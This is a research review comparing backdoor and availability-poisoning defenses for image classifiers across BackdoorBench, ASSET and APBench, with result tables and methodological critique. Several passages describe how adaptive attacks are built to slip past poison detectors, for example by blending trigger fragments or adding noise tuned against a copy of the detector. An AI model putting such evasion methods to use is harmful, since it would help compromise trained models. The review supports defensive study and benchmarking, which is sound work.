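| None | | 83.9 / 93.6 | 96.3 / 93.3 |
| Activation Clustering | Filter | 50.7 / 89.5 | 92.2 / 89.8 |
| Spectral Signatures | Filter | 71.3 / 92.8 | 92.5 / 91.9 |
| ABL | Separate, then unlearn | 29.4 / 69.2 | 32.9 / 70.0 |
| DBD | Separate during training | 15.7 / 76.2 | 38.4 / 79.3 |
| Fine-tuning | Repair | 70.3 / 93.4 | 79.5 / 92.7 |
| Fine-Pruning | Repair | 70.3 / 93.4 | 83.1 / 93.1 |
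| Neural Attention Distillation | Repair | 70.4 / 93.2 | 80.2 / 92.5 |
| Neural Cleanse | Repair | 40.3 / 92.0 | 50.0 / 92.2 |
| ANP | Repair | 13.3 / 88.8 | 3.5 / 86.6 |

ANP has the best balance, losing 5 to 7 points of accuracy. Neural Cleanse either worked well or not at all, which its average doesn't show. At a 5% poisoning ratio, it cut the success rate of three attacks to below 4% but had no effect on the other three, because it found no trigger to remove.

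The repair methods also have an advantage because the protocol provides them with clean photos equal to 5% of the training set, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10. Spectral Signatures, ABL and DBD work from the poisoned data alone. A developer who scraped the whole dataset from the web may have no such clean set, but a developer who downloads a finished network can't filter its training data.

Wu and colleagues conclude from their plot of results at 5% poisoning that most defenses weaken backdoors without a large loss of accuracy. Their evidence is that most points sit at the same height as the undefended model, but height on that plot measures only clean accuracy. The 2022 figures for the same network and poisoning ratio support only the claim about accuracy, since five of the nine defenses left the average attack working on at least 79% of triggered photos.

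### More poison can make an attack easier to remove

Without a defense, attacks generally succeed more often as the poisoned share of the training data grows. Wu and colleagues examined whether this still holds after each defense is applied.

Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, DBD and two newer methods that also pick out poisoned images, D-ST and D-BR, do worse as the poisoning ratio rises. BackdoorBench's explanation is that a filter is likely to miss more poison when there is more of it. A second reason is that poisons make up a larger share of their class. On CIFAR-10, that share rises from roughly 9% at 1% poison to about half at 10%. At that point the guarantee behind Spectral Signatures no longer applies, and Activation Clustering can't be used to identify the smaller group.

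The fixed settings may have predetermined some of these results. The supplement lists a percentile of 85% for Spectral Signatures. If this means that the filter removes the top-scoring 15% of each class, it could remove at most about 1,500 photos from a class that holds about 5,000 poisons. At 5% poison, it could catch fewer than half. At 1%, it could remove all 500 poisons, but it reduced the success rate of BadNets only from 74.7% to 74.2%.

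With fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, Neural Attention Distillation and Neural Cleanse, attack success often rises with the share of poisoned data and then drops sharply. For example, after fine-tuning, the Label Consistent attack still worked on 96.3% of triggered photos when 5% of the data was poisoned, but on only 11.3% when 10% was. Wu and colleagues explain that a network trained on less poison already fits clean photos very well, so extra training on them hardly changes its weights. Before fine-tuning, the network trained on 5% poison correctly classified 99% of the clean photos set aside for fine-tuning, compared with 92% for the network trained on 10% poison.

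That example is extreme. Ten percent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 photos, exactly the number of airplanes, so a clean-label attack at that ratio poisons every airplane in the training set. The network never trains on an ordinary airplane, and its clean accuracy drops from 93.3% to 84.6%. Fine-tuning restores it to 90.8% and removes the backdoor. Few real attackers could poison a whole class or would want to, because the lost accuracy would expose the attack. The pattern also appears, less regularly, in attacks that change labels. Fine-tuning left the success rate of Input-aware, an attack in which the attacker also controls training, at 89.3% with 5% poison and 1.7% with 10%. It failed against Blended at both ratios.

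ABL fails when there is too little poison. Against Label Consistent at 5%, none of the 500 photos it set aside was poisoned, and the attack kept working. At 10%, all 500 were poisoned, and attack success fell to zero. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the gap in loss between poisoned and clean photos, which is wider when there is more poison. A separate measurement in the 2022 supplement is consistent with this. At poisoning ratios of 0.5% and below, the network learned and then forgot poisoned photos more often than clean ones, while at 5% and above it forgot them less often.

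At very low poisoning ratios, ABL can make an attack more successful. BadNets with 0.5% poison succeeded on 50.1% of triggered photos without a defense and 71.8% after ABL. Only 250 photos were poisoned, so at least half of the 500 that ABL unlearned were clean. Each figure comes from a single run, and ABL's results at low ratios varied widely when the researchers repeated the experiments with five random seeds. The other curves kept their general shape, apart from large swings for Neural Cleanse.

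Attacks with little poison therefore matter most for filter design, and Wu and colleagues call defending against them an open problem. The choice of photos to poison also mattered at a 1% poisoning ratio, where choosing at random worked better than choosing the photos a clean network classified with the least confidence. At 10%, the choice made little difference.

### The same filter on another network or dataset

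The 2022 grid also includes every pairing on four other networks. The table again lists attack success, then clean accuracy, here for the Blended attack on CIFAR-10 at a 1% poisoning ratio.

| Network | No defense | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures | ABL | DBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 94.9 / 93.8 | 86.1 / 89.8 | 93.3 / 93.3 | 0.2 / 66.3 | 8.0 / 70.2 |
| VGG-19 | 89.5 / 90.5 | 75.2 / 85.6 | 80.6 / 89.2 | 91.7 / 89.4 | 0.0 / 10.0 |
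| MobileNetV3-Large | 87.1 / 84.0 | 54.6 / 73.2 | 73.3 / 80.5 | 20.3 / 77.9 | 5.3 / 56.9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 79.3 / 86.7 | 31.9 / 75.9 | 2.0 / 83.8 | 12.2 / 64.0 | 3.2 / 69.9 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 10.9 / 61.6 | 7.4 / 43.9 | 7.3 / 47.6 | 3.8 / 35.3 | 21.2 / 54.6 |

Spectral Signatures did almost nothing on a ResNet-18 but nearly eliminated the same attack on a DenseNet-161, so a paper that tested only one of these networks could report the filter as useless or as excellent. The EfficientNet-B3 results are little help in judging any filter, because the undefended network classified only 61.6% of ordinary photos correctly and the attack hardly worked. The 2024 version replaced the weaker networks, and all four of its networks exceed 92% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10.

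DBD's 0% attack success on VGG-19 comes from a network that gives the same answer for every photo. Its accuracy is 10%, which is chance, and the attack fails only because that answer is not "airplane", the attacker's target. In other VGG-19 runs the answer was "airplane", and attack success was 100%. The supplement describes DBD as unstable on this version of VGG-19 and omits it from the graphs, but the full tables include its results.

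Results also varied by dataset. In the 2022 plots, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures varied least between datasets, but most attacks still worked against them on CIFAR-10 at the same 5% share, so their results may have been stable because they consistently failed. In the 2024 version, most defenses did much worse on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) than on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. Wu and colleagues conclude that defenses need testing on larger datasets.

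For class-by-class filters, the main cause may be the share of poison in the target class rather than size. A 5% poisoning ratio on Tiny ImageNet means 5,000 poisoned photos, but each class has only 500 real ones. After relabeling, the poisons make up about 91% of the target class, compared with about a third on CIFAR-10. Activation Clustering treats the smaller of two groups as poison, so it would tend to discard the real photos.

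### Measures beyond attack success

BackdoorBench adds robust accuracy, the share of triggered photos that the model classifies correctly. A defense can stop the trigger from producing the target class while the model still misclassifies triggered photos. After ABL, the SIG attack with 1% poisoned data had a success rate of 0%, but the model classified only 20.5% of triggered photos correctly. In the 2024 results, the shortfall in robust accuracy grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 up to Tiny ImageNet.

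Robust accuracy excludes photos from the target class, so comparing it with clean accuracy can reveal damage to that class. With BadNets at a 10% poisoning ratio, the model defended by ABL had a robust accuracy of 89.0% and a clean accuracy of 83.3%. If it classified triggered photos about as well as ordinary ones, it would recognise only about a third of airplanes, the target class. In that case, ABL would have taught the model to avoid the answer "airplane" as well as the backdoor.

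The 2024 version also combines two measures into one score, the defense effectiveness rate:

DER = [max(0, drop in attack success) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

Both drops are fractions, so a defense that changes nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores close to 1. The robust improvement rate uses the same formula but replaces the drop in attack success with the gain in robust accuracy.

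DER gives a point of clean accuracy the same weight as a point of attack success, which favors defenses that damage clean accuracy. Against SIG with 5% poison, ABL cut attack success from 97.1% to 0% but also cut clean accuracy from 93.6% to 46.1%. Its DER is 0.75, even though the resulting model misclassifies more than half of clean images. The highest possible DER also depends on the strength of the attack. BadNets with 0.1% poison succeeds only 1.2% of the time, so no defense can score above 0.51 against it. An average over all poisoning ratios would mix such cases with ones where 0.99 is possible.

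### What a fixed grid leaves out

Wu and colleagues did not tune each method because there are too many possible settings, and because the best result from a long search would mean little to a defender who has no rule for finding those settings. As a result, a poor score can reflect a poor default. In a small sensitivity test with 10% poison on CIFAR-10, ABL removed a BadNets trigger one pixel wide when its flooding value (a floor on the training loss) was between 0.1 and 0.9. At 1.3, the network collapsed to 10% accuracy with 100% attack success. The default of 0.5 worked in that test, but with VGG-19 on the traffic signs, the network collapsed at 0.5 against the same trigger.

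The attacks also use the same settings against every defense instead of adapting to it, so a low attack success rate in the grid shows only how a defense handles known attacks. A high success rate is more informative because an adaptive attacker could do at least as well.

Most photos in the grid are 32 or 64 pixels wide, and nearly all the networks train from scratch. The 2022 supplement includes two small tests outside those limits. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 0.1% poison, BadNets succeeded on 75.9% of triggered photos and Blended on 98.6%, but the researchers ran no defenses. They also fine-tuned a pre-trained vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison. Every attack succeeded on more than 92% of triggered photos. ABL left five of the six attacks above 86% success. Against BadNets, the attack it had handled best on a ResNet-18,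 it reduced the network to chance accuracy. Fine-tuning and Neural Cleanse mostly lowered attack success but also cut accuracy by half or more. The researchers attribute these weak results to defenses that suit older image networks better than transformers.

The project's website has a leaderboard with the result of every pairing and a collection of the poisoned datasets and trained networks. Readers can look up results by dataset, network, attack and poisoning ratio, and designers can test a new filter on the same poisoned data used to test older ones. The journal version of *BackdoorBench* reports the same 11,492 pairings and increases the number of analysis tools from 18 to 23.

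## Backdoor-sample detectors under supervised, self-supervised and transfer training

BackdoorBench trained nearly all its networks from scratch on labelled photos. Many developers instead start from a pre-trained network, or pre-train their own on unlabelled images (self-supervised training). *ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compares filters in 56 attack settings that cover all these kinds of training. It tests seven existing filters, though only five ran in any self-supervised setting, and a new one, also called ASSET (Active Separation via Offset). The paper calls the filters detectors because finding the poison is harder than removing it.

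| Detector | What it examines | What it treats as a sign of poison |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Features | The example lies far out along the direction of greatest variation |
| SPECTRE | Features | The same, after clean examples have helped the poison stand out |
| Activation Clustering | Features | The example falls in a suspicious group when its class splits in two |
| Beatrix | Features | The features relate to one another in unusual ways |
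| ABL | Training loss | The loss falls fastest early in training |
| STRIP | Predictions | The prediction stays confident when other images are blended in |
| CT (confusion training) | Labels | A network still predicts the label after training on clean images with random labels |

### The assumption of separate groups

Feature-based detectors assume that the poisoned and clean examples in a class form separate groups in feature space. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, offer a reason why this often holds. To classify a triggered cat photo as an airplane, a network has to respond to the trigger strongly enough to outweigh the photo's cat features. That response separates the photo from real airplanes in feature space.

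"Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses" reports that poisoned and clean images formed separate groups in the network's learned features under all six published attacks tested, each with 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 (0.3% of the data). The paper also introduces two adaptive attacks designed to merge the groups. In both, the attacker adds the trigger to extra images but leaves their labels correct, so the network can't rely on the trigger alone and has to combine it with the rest of the image. The attacker also weakens the trigger in the training data and uses the full version only at test time, which keeps the attack effective.

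Adaptive-Blend uses 150 extra photos. It cuts a trigger picture into 16 pieces and faintly blends half of them into each poisoned photo. Adaptive-Patch uses 300 extra photos and pastes one of four small patches on each poisoned photo. SCAn, the additional detector in this test, flags a class whose features seem to come from two different kinds of object.

| Share of poison removed | Average over six published attacks | Adaptive-Blend | Adaptive-Patch |
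|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 76.7% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation Clustering | 32.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SCAn | 70.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SPECTRE | 99.4% | 6.9% | 0.0% |

Adaptive-Patch succeeded on 97.5% of triggered images without a defense and on at least 93% after each of the four filters. Adaptive-Blend succeeded on 76.5% without a defense and on more than 60% after each filter. These tests favored the filters, because Qi and colleagues trained the scoring network with and without data augmentation and reported the result that was better for the filter.

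SPECTRE still found 84% of the poisons when the ordinary Blended attack used only 50, so using fewer poisons was not enough to evade it. Adaptive-Blend needed both parts of its design. Without the correctly labelled photos, SPECTRE found 67.3% of its poisons. With the full trigger in the training data, SPECTRE found 28.0%, and the attack worked only 52.1% of the time when no defense was used.

Both attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned samples, and on a VGG-16 network Spectral Signatures removed more than half the poison from each. Neural Cleanse, which ignores features, cut the success rate of Adaptive-Patch to 2.2%. But the feature-based detectors sometimes missed ordinary attacks too. On German traffic signs, SPECTRE removed none of the poison from three of the four published attacks.

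*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that detecting poisoned samples is ill-defined without assumptions, so every defense has to assume something about the data or the attack.

### How ASSET forces the groups apart

ASSET trains a network to treat poisoned and clean images differently, instead of relying on ordinary training to separate them. The defender needs a small base set of clean images, which can be unlabelled. Pan and colleagues used 1,000 images from the test set.

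For each image, they measure how much the network's scores for the k classes differ from one another:

L = (1/k) Σᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)²

Here fᵢ is the score for class i and f̄ is the average score. If the network scores every class equally, L is zero. ASSET trains a detector network to minimise

(average L on the base set) − (average L on the training set)

This lowers L on the base set and raises it on the training set. Clean training images resemble the base set, so the two effects roughly cancel for them. Poisoned images have no counterpart in the base set, so their L rises.

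This simple version fails when poison is rare, because the clean images dominate each training batch. It also fails when the attack takes many epochs to work, because the network has time to memorise individual images. ASSET therefore adds an inner loop that picks out the likely poisons in each batch:

1. The defender trains an ordinary network on the suspect data.
2. The detector network takes a training step that lowers L on a batch from the base set.
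3. A small second network reads the ordinary network's outputs and learns to answer 0 for base images and 1 for images from a training batch. Clean images get both lessons, so the answers for them stay uncertain, while the answers for poisons move towards 1.
4. An outlier test selects the images with the most extreme answers. Its cut-off adapts to each batch, since some batches contain more poison than others.
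5. The detector network takes a step that raises the loss on the selected images only. If the training set has labels, this step uses the ordinary classification loss, which works faster. Otherwise it uses L.
6. After many rounds of steps 2 to 5, the detector network computes the loss of every training image.

To decide how many images to remove, ASSET sets aside the half with the highest losses and fits a bell curve to the rest. It then removes every image whose loss has a density below 10⁻⁶ under that curve. The defender doesn't have to guess the poisoned share, but the method assumes it is at most half.

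The inner loop makes a large difference when there is less poison. Against BadNets at 5% poison, the simple version caught 39.0% of the poisoned images and discarded 37.3% of the clean ones, while the full version caught 99.5% of the poisoned images. At 20% poison, the simple version already caught 96.6%.

Pan and colleagues support their approach with a theorem that a perfect detector exists if no poisoned image could also occur as a clean one, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find that detector from 1,000 clean images.

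### Training from scratch with labels

The supervised tests used a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and covered seven attacks. BadNets and Blended poisoned 5% of the training data, and WaNet, which warps each photo slightly, poisoned 10%. ISSBA (which hides a different pattern in each photo), Label Consistent and Sleeper Agent each poisoned 1%, and Narcissus poisoned 0.05%, or 25 photos. Label Consistent, Sleeper Agent and Narcissus are clean-label attacks.

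| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | True positive rate, Narcissus only | Attack success after filtering | Clean accuracy after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 94.3% | 94.1% |
| Spectral Signatures | 51.9% | 3.6% | 0% | 52.1% | 93.8% |
| SPECTRE | 68.2% | 3.1% | 0% | 50.9% | 93.8% |
| Beatrix | 70.4% | 1.5% | 12% | 39.0% | 94.2% |
| Activation Clustering | 48.9% | 32.0% | 0% | 67.1% | 85.0% |
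| ABL | 60.4% | 3.2% | 0% | 59.6% | 93.2% |
| STRIP | 40.0% | 6.4% | 0% | 57.8% | 91.3% |
| CT | 83.5% | 5.0% | 0% | 19.9% | 92.6% |
| ASSET | 95.8% | 1.5% | 92% | 2.7% | 94.6% |

All columns except the Narcissus one are averages over the seven attacks. SPECTRE caught more than 99% of the poisons from two clean-label attacks, Label Consistent and Sleeper Agent. Narcissus, also a clean-label attack, is harder to detect because its attacker optimises the trigger to resemble the target class's own features. Six of the seven older detectors found none of its 25 poisons, and Beatrix found three.

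ASSET's lead over CT comes entirely from the Narcissus attack. On the other six attacks, CT caught 97.5% of the poison on average and ASSET caught 96.4%, but ASSET discarded about a third as many clean images. Several of the researchers who built the adaptive attacks against feature-based detectors also designed CT.

The older filters, Spectral Signatures, SPECTRE and ABL, also seem to have been given the number of poisons, since their false positive rates fit a rule of removing 1.5 times as many images as there are poisons. The paper lists a 100% attack success rate after SPECTRE filtered the Label Consistent poison and the model was retrained. This looks like an error, because SPECTRE removed 99.8% of the poison and left only one poisoned image.

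Pan and colleagues also varied the poisoned share. The table shows how many BadNets poisons each detector missed.

| Poisons in the training set | 25 | 500 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 25 | 37 | 109 | 817 | 7,963 |
| SPECTRE | 23 | 23 | 109 | 170 | 158 |
| Beatrix | 13 | 13 | 155 | 113 | 264 |
| Activation Clustering | 22 | 416 | 238 | 1,086 | 774 |
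| ABL | 7 | 32 | 365 | 4,590 | 1,944 |
| STRIP | 19 | 446 | 1,866 | 330 | 1,001 |
| CT | 1 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 25,000 |
| ASSET | 0 | 17 | 13 | 7 | 4 |

BackdoorBench also found that several filters do worse as the poisoned share of the data rises. CT fails most abruptly, missing every poisoned sample when half the data is poisoned, perhaps because its designers tuned its settings for small poisoned shares.

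Pan and colleagues count a defense as failed if more than 30 poisons remain, because that many still produced attack success rates above 30% in their tests. By this rule, Spectral Signatures passes when the training data contains 25 poisons, even though it caught none of them. The rule also doesn't work for other attacks, since Narcissus succeeded on 99.7% of triggered images with 25 poisons.

### Training without labels

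In self-supervised learning, a network first learns features from unlabelled images, and the developer then trains a final layer on a small labelled set. SimCLR, a common method for the first step, trains the network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same photo and different features to different photos. In these tests, the attacker poisoned only the unlabelled images.

Most of the older detectors need labels. Pan and colleagues left out CT, which can't work without them, and STRIP, which depends on a classifier's predictions, and adapted the other five. Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE used features from the self-supervised network, and ABL used that network's training loss. Beatrix and Activation Clustering normally examine one class at a time, so without labels they had to process all the images together. Activation Clustering therefore split the whole dataset in two,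 but the biggest difference among photos of ten kinds of object is unlikely to be whether they contain a trigger.

The table lists the true positive rate, then the false positive rate, for SimCLR on CIFAR-10. The first two attacks paste a checkerboard or a coloured square on half the photos of one class. The third, CTRL, hides its trigger in the frequencies of the colour channels and poisons 1% of the data.

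| Detector | Checkerboard | Coloured square | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 0.1% / 7.9% | 0.4% / 7.9% | 1.2% / 1.5% |
| SPECTRE | 0.6% / 7.9% | 2.4% / 7.8% | 0.4% / 1.5% |
| Beatrix | 0.9% / 7.9% | 2.8% / 7.8% | 73.4% / 2.8% |
| Activation Clustering | 6.7% / 28.6% | 9.9% / 28.4% | 36.8% / 21.3% |
| ABL | 5.8% / 7.6% | 6.2% / 7.6% | 20.2% / 1.3% |
| ASSET | 91.5% / 0.7% | 96.0% / 0.3% | 97.4% / 0.7% |

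Some of the paper's tables list 0.5% poison for the first two attacks, and others list 5%. Half of one class is 2,500 photos, or 5% of the training set, and the false positive rates are consistent with that figure.

On those two attacks, the older detectors did worse than chance. Four of them removed about 3,750 images each, and removing that many at random would have caught 7.5% of the poison. The missed poison did little harm because both attacks succeeded on fewer than 10% of triggered images even without a defense. Pan and colleagues suggest that poison is hard to detect when the network barely responds to the trigger.

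CTRL is the more useful test because the paper reports an attack success rate of 81.4% without a defense (61.4% in another table). Beatrix reduced the success rate to 16.8% and ASSET to 2.5%. The abstract reports that ASSET's average detection rate is 69.3 points above that of the best older method, but the gap on CTRL alone is 24 points.

ASSET also found at least 91% of the poisoned samples under three other self-supervised methods on CIFAR-10. With a vision transformer on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which has about 128,000 larger images, it found between 88.6% and 98.8%. The paper gives no results for the older detectors on this subset, so we can't tell how much ASSET improves on them there.

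### Fine-tuning and transfer learning

The older detectors all run unchanged on pre-trained networks, but most find less poison there. Pan and colleagues started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet and tested fine-tuning and transfer learning on poisoned CIFAR-10.

The comparison uses averages over different attacks, which mixes the effect of the training method with that of the attack. Two attacks at 20% poison allow a closer comparison, because the paper also reports how many poisons each detector missed when the network trained from scratch. The table gives true positive rates.

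| Detector | BadNets, from scratch | BadNets, fine-tuning | Blended, from scratch | Blended, transfer learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 91.8% | 82.3% | 97.7% | 11.6% |
| SPECTRE | 98.3% | 85.1% | 99.7% | 68.5% |
| Beatrix | 98.9% | 64.4% | 99.7% | 13.1% |
| Activation Clustering | 89.1% | 21.6% | 96.9% | 0.6% |
| ABL | 54.1% | 59.8% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| STRIP | 96.7% | 92.3% | 83.3% | 67.1% |
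| CT | 99.8% | 94.6% | 63.4% | 0.0% |
| ASSET | 99.9% | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

The four feature-based detectors lost the most performance in fine-tuning, while ABL, which uses the loss, hardly changed. Pan and colleagues explain that a pre-trained network already has useful features, so poisoned and clean images overlap more than after training from scratch. In transfer learning, the features are frozen and can't develop a strong response to the trigger, and three of the four detectors missed almost 90% or more of the Blended poison.

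Against Blended, Spectral Signatures removed 34.6% of the clean data and Activation Clustering removed 46.9%, while CT removed nothing. The attack still succeeded on more than 91% of triggered images after each of the seven older filters, compared with 16.2% after ASSET.

Some of the older detectors did better against Hidden Trigger Backdoor, and Beatrix found 89.6% of that attack's poisons. They have the features of a different class, so they stand out even in a frozen network. The same may be true of Bullseye Polytope, which EPIC, Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering stopped in earlier transfer tests.

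According to the abstract, ASSET leads the best older method by 33.2 points in this setting, but the gap in the paper's table is 26.8 points (ASSET averages 97.2% and SPECTRE 70.4%). The gap is smaller on STL-10, where a vision transformer was trained on larger images, with ASSET averaging 96.8% and CT 94.0%. However, the Blended attack still succeeded 90.2% of the time after CT.

### Ways to defeat ASSET

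ASSET's performance depends heavily on its base set. Ten clean images were enough to catch 98.2% of the BadNets poison, and images from the similar CIFAR-100 dataset worked almost as well as images from CIFAR-10. With traffic signs as the base set, however, ASSET flagged every clean image and none of the poisoned ones.

Poison in the base set does more damage. One poisoned image among the set's 1,000 lowered the true positive rate from 99.5% to 85.4%, and ten lowered it to 0.16%. If 1% of a dataset is poisoned, a random sample of 1,000 images contains about ten poisoned ones, so a developer can't draw the base set from the suspect data without checking it.

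Pan and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, in which the attacker trains a copy of the detector and adds noise to each poison to lower the loss that the copy assigns to it. When the attacker knew the defender's networks, ASSET's true positive rate fell to 60.6% for BadNets, 41.4% for Label Consistent and 36.0% for Narcissus. After filtering, BadNets still succeeded on 58.3% of triggered images. The noise also weakened some of the attacks, and Narcissus succeeded only 25.3% of the time without a defense.

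The defender can respond by training the network to misclassify the flagged images, as ABL does. This reduced every attack's success rate to below 4%, but ASSET had wrongly flagged 37.3% of the clean images in the Label Consistent test, where clean accuracy dropped to 71.2%. When the attacker prepared the noise on a different type of network, the success rate was below 9% after ordinary filtering.

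ASSET's tests don't include Adaptive-Blend or Adaptive-Patch, so they don't show whether forcing the groups apart works against poisons made to blend in.

### Later detectors and larger datasets

In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) report that ASSET also fails against partial backdoors, in which the trigger works only on inputs from one chosen class, and flags too many images when the dataset is clean. These false positives may occur because the inner loop looks for the most suspicious images in every batch, whether or not any are poisoned. They matter in practice because most datasets that a developer checks will probably be clean.

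Their own detector, Telltale, needs no base set. It records each example's loss throughout training and keeps the part after the network has settled. It then converts this record into frequencies and clusters the examples. The clustering method doesn't fix the number of groups in advance, so a clean dataset should produce one group. Gao and colleagues report that Telltale caught at least 95.52% of the poison in every test, with a false positive rate of at most 0.61%. They also confirm that CT fails against Narcissus. As with ASSET, these results come from the detector's designers.

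Datasets with many classes pose a different problem for feature-based detectors. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, built a backdoor that can make a model assign an image to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With 2,000 poisons, or two per class, it succeeded 80.1% of the time. They report that STRIP detects it poorly because of a high false positive rate. They didn't test detectors that examine one class at a time, but two poisons in a class of more than a thousand photos would hardly form a group for those detectors to find.

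Pan and colleagues left out models trained on image-text pairs, such as CLIP, because the captions add another form of supervision. Schneider and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch and called for research on fine-tuning large pre-trained models, including CLIP, on poisoned data.

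## APBench: when most of the training set is poisoned

Confusion training missed every poisoned image once half of the data was poisoned, and ASSET assumes that at most half is poisoned. Availability attacks on images usually alter every photo in the set. The attacker is often the photos' owner, who wants to stop other people from training on them. *APBench* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared eight defenses under these conditions. None of them is a filter, since a filter would have no clean photos to keep.

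### The attacks and the defenses

The benchmark has nine attacks on networks trained with labels and two on networks trained without them. Its datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photos of house numbers) and a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

The nine attacks leave the labels alone and change the photos slightly, usually to create a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training set but doesn't appear in ordinary photos. EM adds the error-minimising noise of Huang and colleagues. HYPO makes similar noise with a pre-trained network, and REM with a network trained to resist small changes. DC trains a second network to generate the noise, NTGA replaces the victim network with a mathematical approximation, and TAP gives each photo faint features of a wrong class. The other three need no network: LSP adds blocks of colour, AR adds noise in which each pixel depends on earlier ones,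 and OPS changes a single pixel.

Four of the defenses simply blur the photos, convert them to grayscale, cut them to 2 bits per colour value, or apply heavy JPEG compression. AVATAR adds noise to each photo and uses an image-generating model to restore it. UEraser-Lite applies strong random alterations, while UEraser-Max makes five altered versions of each photo and trains on the one with the highest loss. Adversarial training changes each photo at every step, by up to 8 per pixel, in the direction that raises the loss. Qin and colleagues also tested ordinary augmentations, such as CutMix, which pastes part of one photo into another.

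The table lists test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 trained on fully poisoned data. The same network reaches 94.32% on clean data.

| Attack | No defense | CutMix | Grayscale | JPEG | UEraser-Max | AVATAR | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC | 15.19 | 17.91 | 85.55 | 83.57 | 92.17 | 82.10 | 76.85 |
| EM | 20.78 | 22.28 | 92.03 | 80.72 | 93.61 | 75.62 | 82.51 |
| REM | 17.47 | 26.22 | 92.27 | 85.44 | 92.43 | 82.42 | 77.46 |
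| HYPO | 70.38 | 67.12 | 63.35 | 85.21 | 88.44 | 85.94 | 81.49 |
| NTGA | 22.76 | 12.91 | 70.41 | 68.72 | 86.78 | 86.22 | 69.70 |
| TAP | 6.27 | 14.21 | 11.01 | 84.08 | 79.05 | 87.75 | 79.92 |
| LSP | 13.06 | 17.69 | 64.70 | 80.14 | 92.83 | 76.90 | 81.38 |
| AR | 11.74 | 12.60 | 35.17 | 84.75 | 90.12 | 88.60 | 81.15 |
| OPS | 14.69 | 64.72 | 19.88 | 78.48 | 77.99 | 66.16 | 14.95 |

UEraser-Max did best, averaging 88%. AVATAR and JPEG compression both averaged 81%, and AVATAR beat JPEG against only four of the nine attacks, although Qin and colleagues write that it also generally beats image compression. JPEG beat adversarial training against six attacks. Grayscale worked very well against EM and REM but hardly at all against TAP, so a developer who doesn't know the attack can't rely on it.

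The main tables don't show how much each defense lowers accuracy when the data is clean. *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that JPEG compression lowers accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 from 94.59% to 85.15%. JPEG therefore came close to its best possible accuracy against most of the nine attacks, and the remaining loss came mostly from the compression. The same paper lists 79.88% for UEraser-Max on clean data, far below that defense's best results on poisoned data in the benchmark, so the accuracy it loses must depend on its settings.

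Training length also differed between defenses. The appendix lists 60 epochs for CutMix, 300 for UEraser-Max, and a default of 50 for CIFAR-10, although the main text gives that default as 200. Longer training may account for part of UEraser-Max's lead.

The defenses recovered less on larger images. Against EM on the ImageNet subset, UEraser-Max reached 44.07% accuracy and JPEG reached 31.73%, compared with 72.44% for clean training. Doubling EM's pixel limit to 16 on CIFAR-10 cut JPEG's accuracy from 80.72% to 55.96%, but UEraser-Max still reached 88.09%.

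### How much a few clean photos help

Qin and colleagues also poisoned only 20% to 80% of CIFAR-10 and found that the attacks mostly failed when the poisoned share was small. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, report figures for AUE, a version of EM that uses stronger augmentation to prepare the noise.

| Poisoned share of CIFAR-10 | Clean photos | Test accuracy |
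|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 18.9% |
| 95% | 2,500 | 75.6% |
| 90% | 5,000 | 82.2% |
| 80% | 10,000 | 87.6% |
| 0% | 50,000 | 95.5% |

The first 2,500 clean photos add almost 57 points, and the next 2,500 add fewer than 7. If an owner poisons only 95% of a dataset to protect it, the network therefore avoids most of the damage, even though it still trains on 47,500 poisoned photos.

If 80% of the training data is poisoned, a developer with a perfect filter trains on the remaining 10,000 clean photos instead of the full mixture. Whether that helps depends on how the poisoned photos were affecting training. Huang and colleagues compared training on the clean part alone, the poisoned part alone and both together. Later papers repeat the test, and *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) concludes that poisoned classes contribute almost nothing to training. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports that adding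 poisoned photos to clean ones raises accuracy only slightly.

If AUE behaves the same way, the perfect filter would leave accuracy at about 87.6%, the same as with no filter. It can't close the 8-point gap to clean training because that gap comes from the 40,000 photos the network can't learn from, and the filter discards them.

A filter that makes mistakes would lower accuracy. Suppose it keeps 10,000 photos and 5,000 of them are clean, 2.5 times as many as random selection would give. With that many clean photos, the table suggests an accuracy of about 82%, more than 5 points below training on everything.

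Defenses that repair photos don't have this limit. UEraser-Max reached more than 92% against four of the fully poisoned datasets, while the perfect filter reached 87.6% when a fifth of the data was clean. The comparison is rough because APBench didn't include AUE.

The poisoned share of each class matters too. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) describes a test in which only the bird photos in CIFAR-10 carry noise. The trained network misclassifies birds but rarely mistakes other things for birds. Only a tenth of the data is poisoned, but a filter that removed all of it would leave no bird photos to train on.

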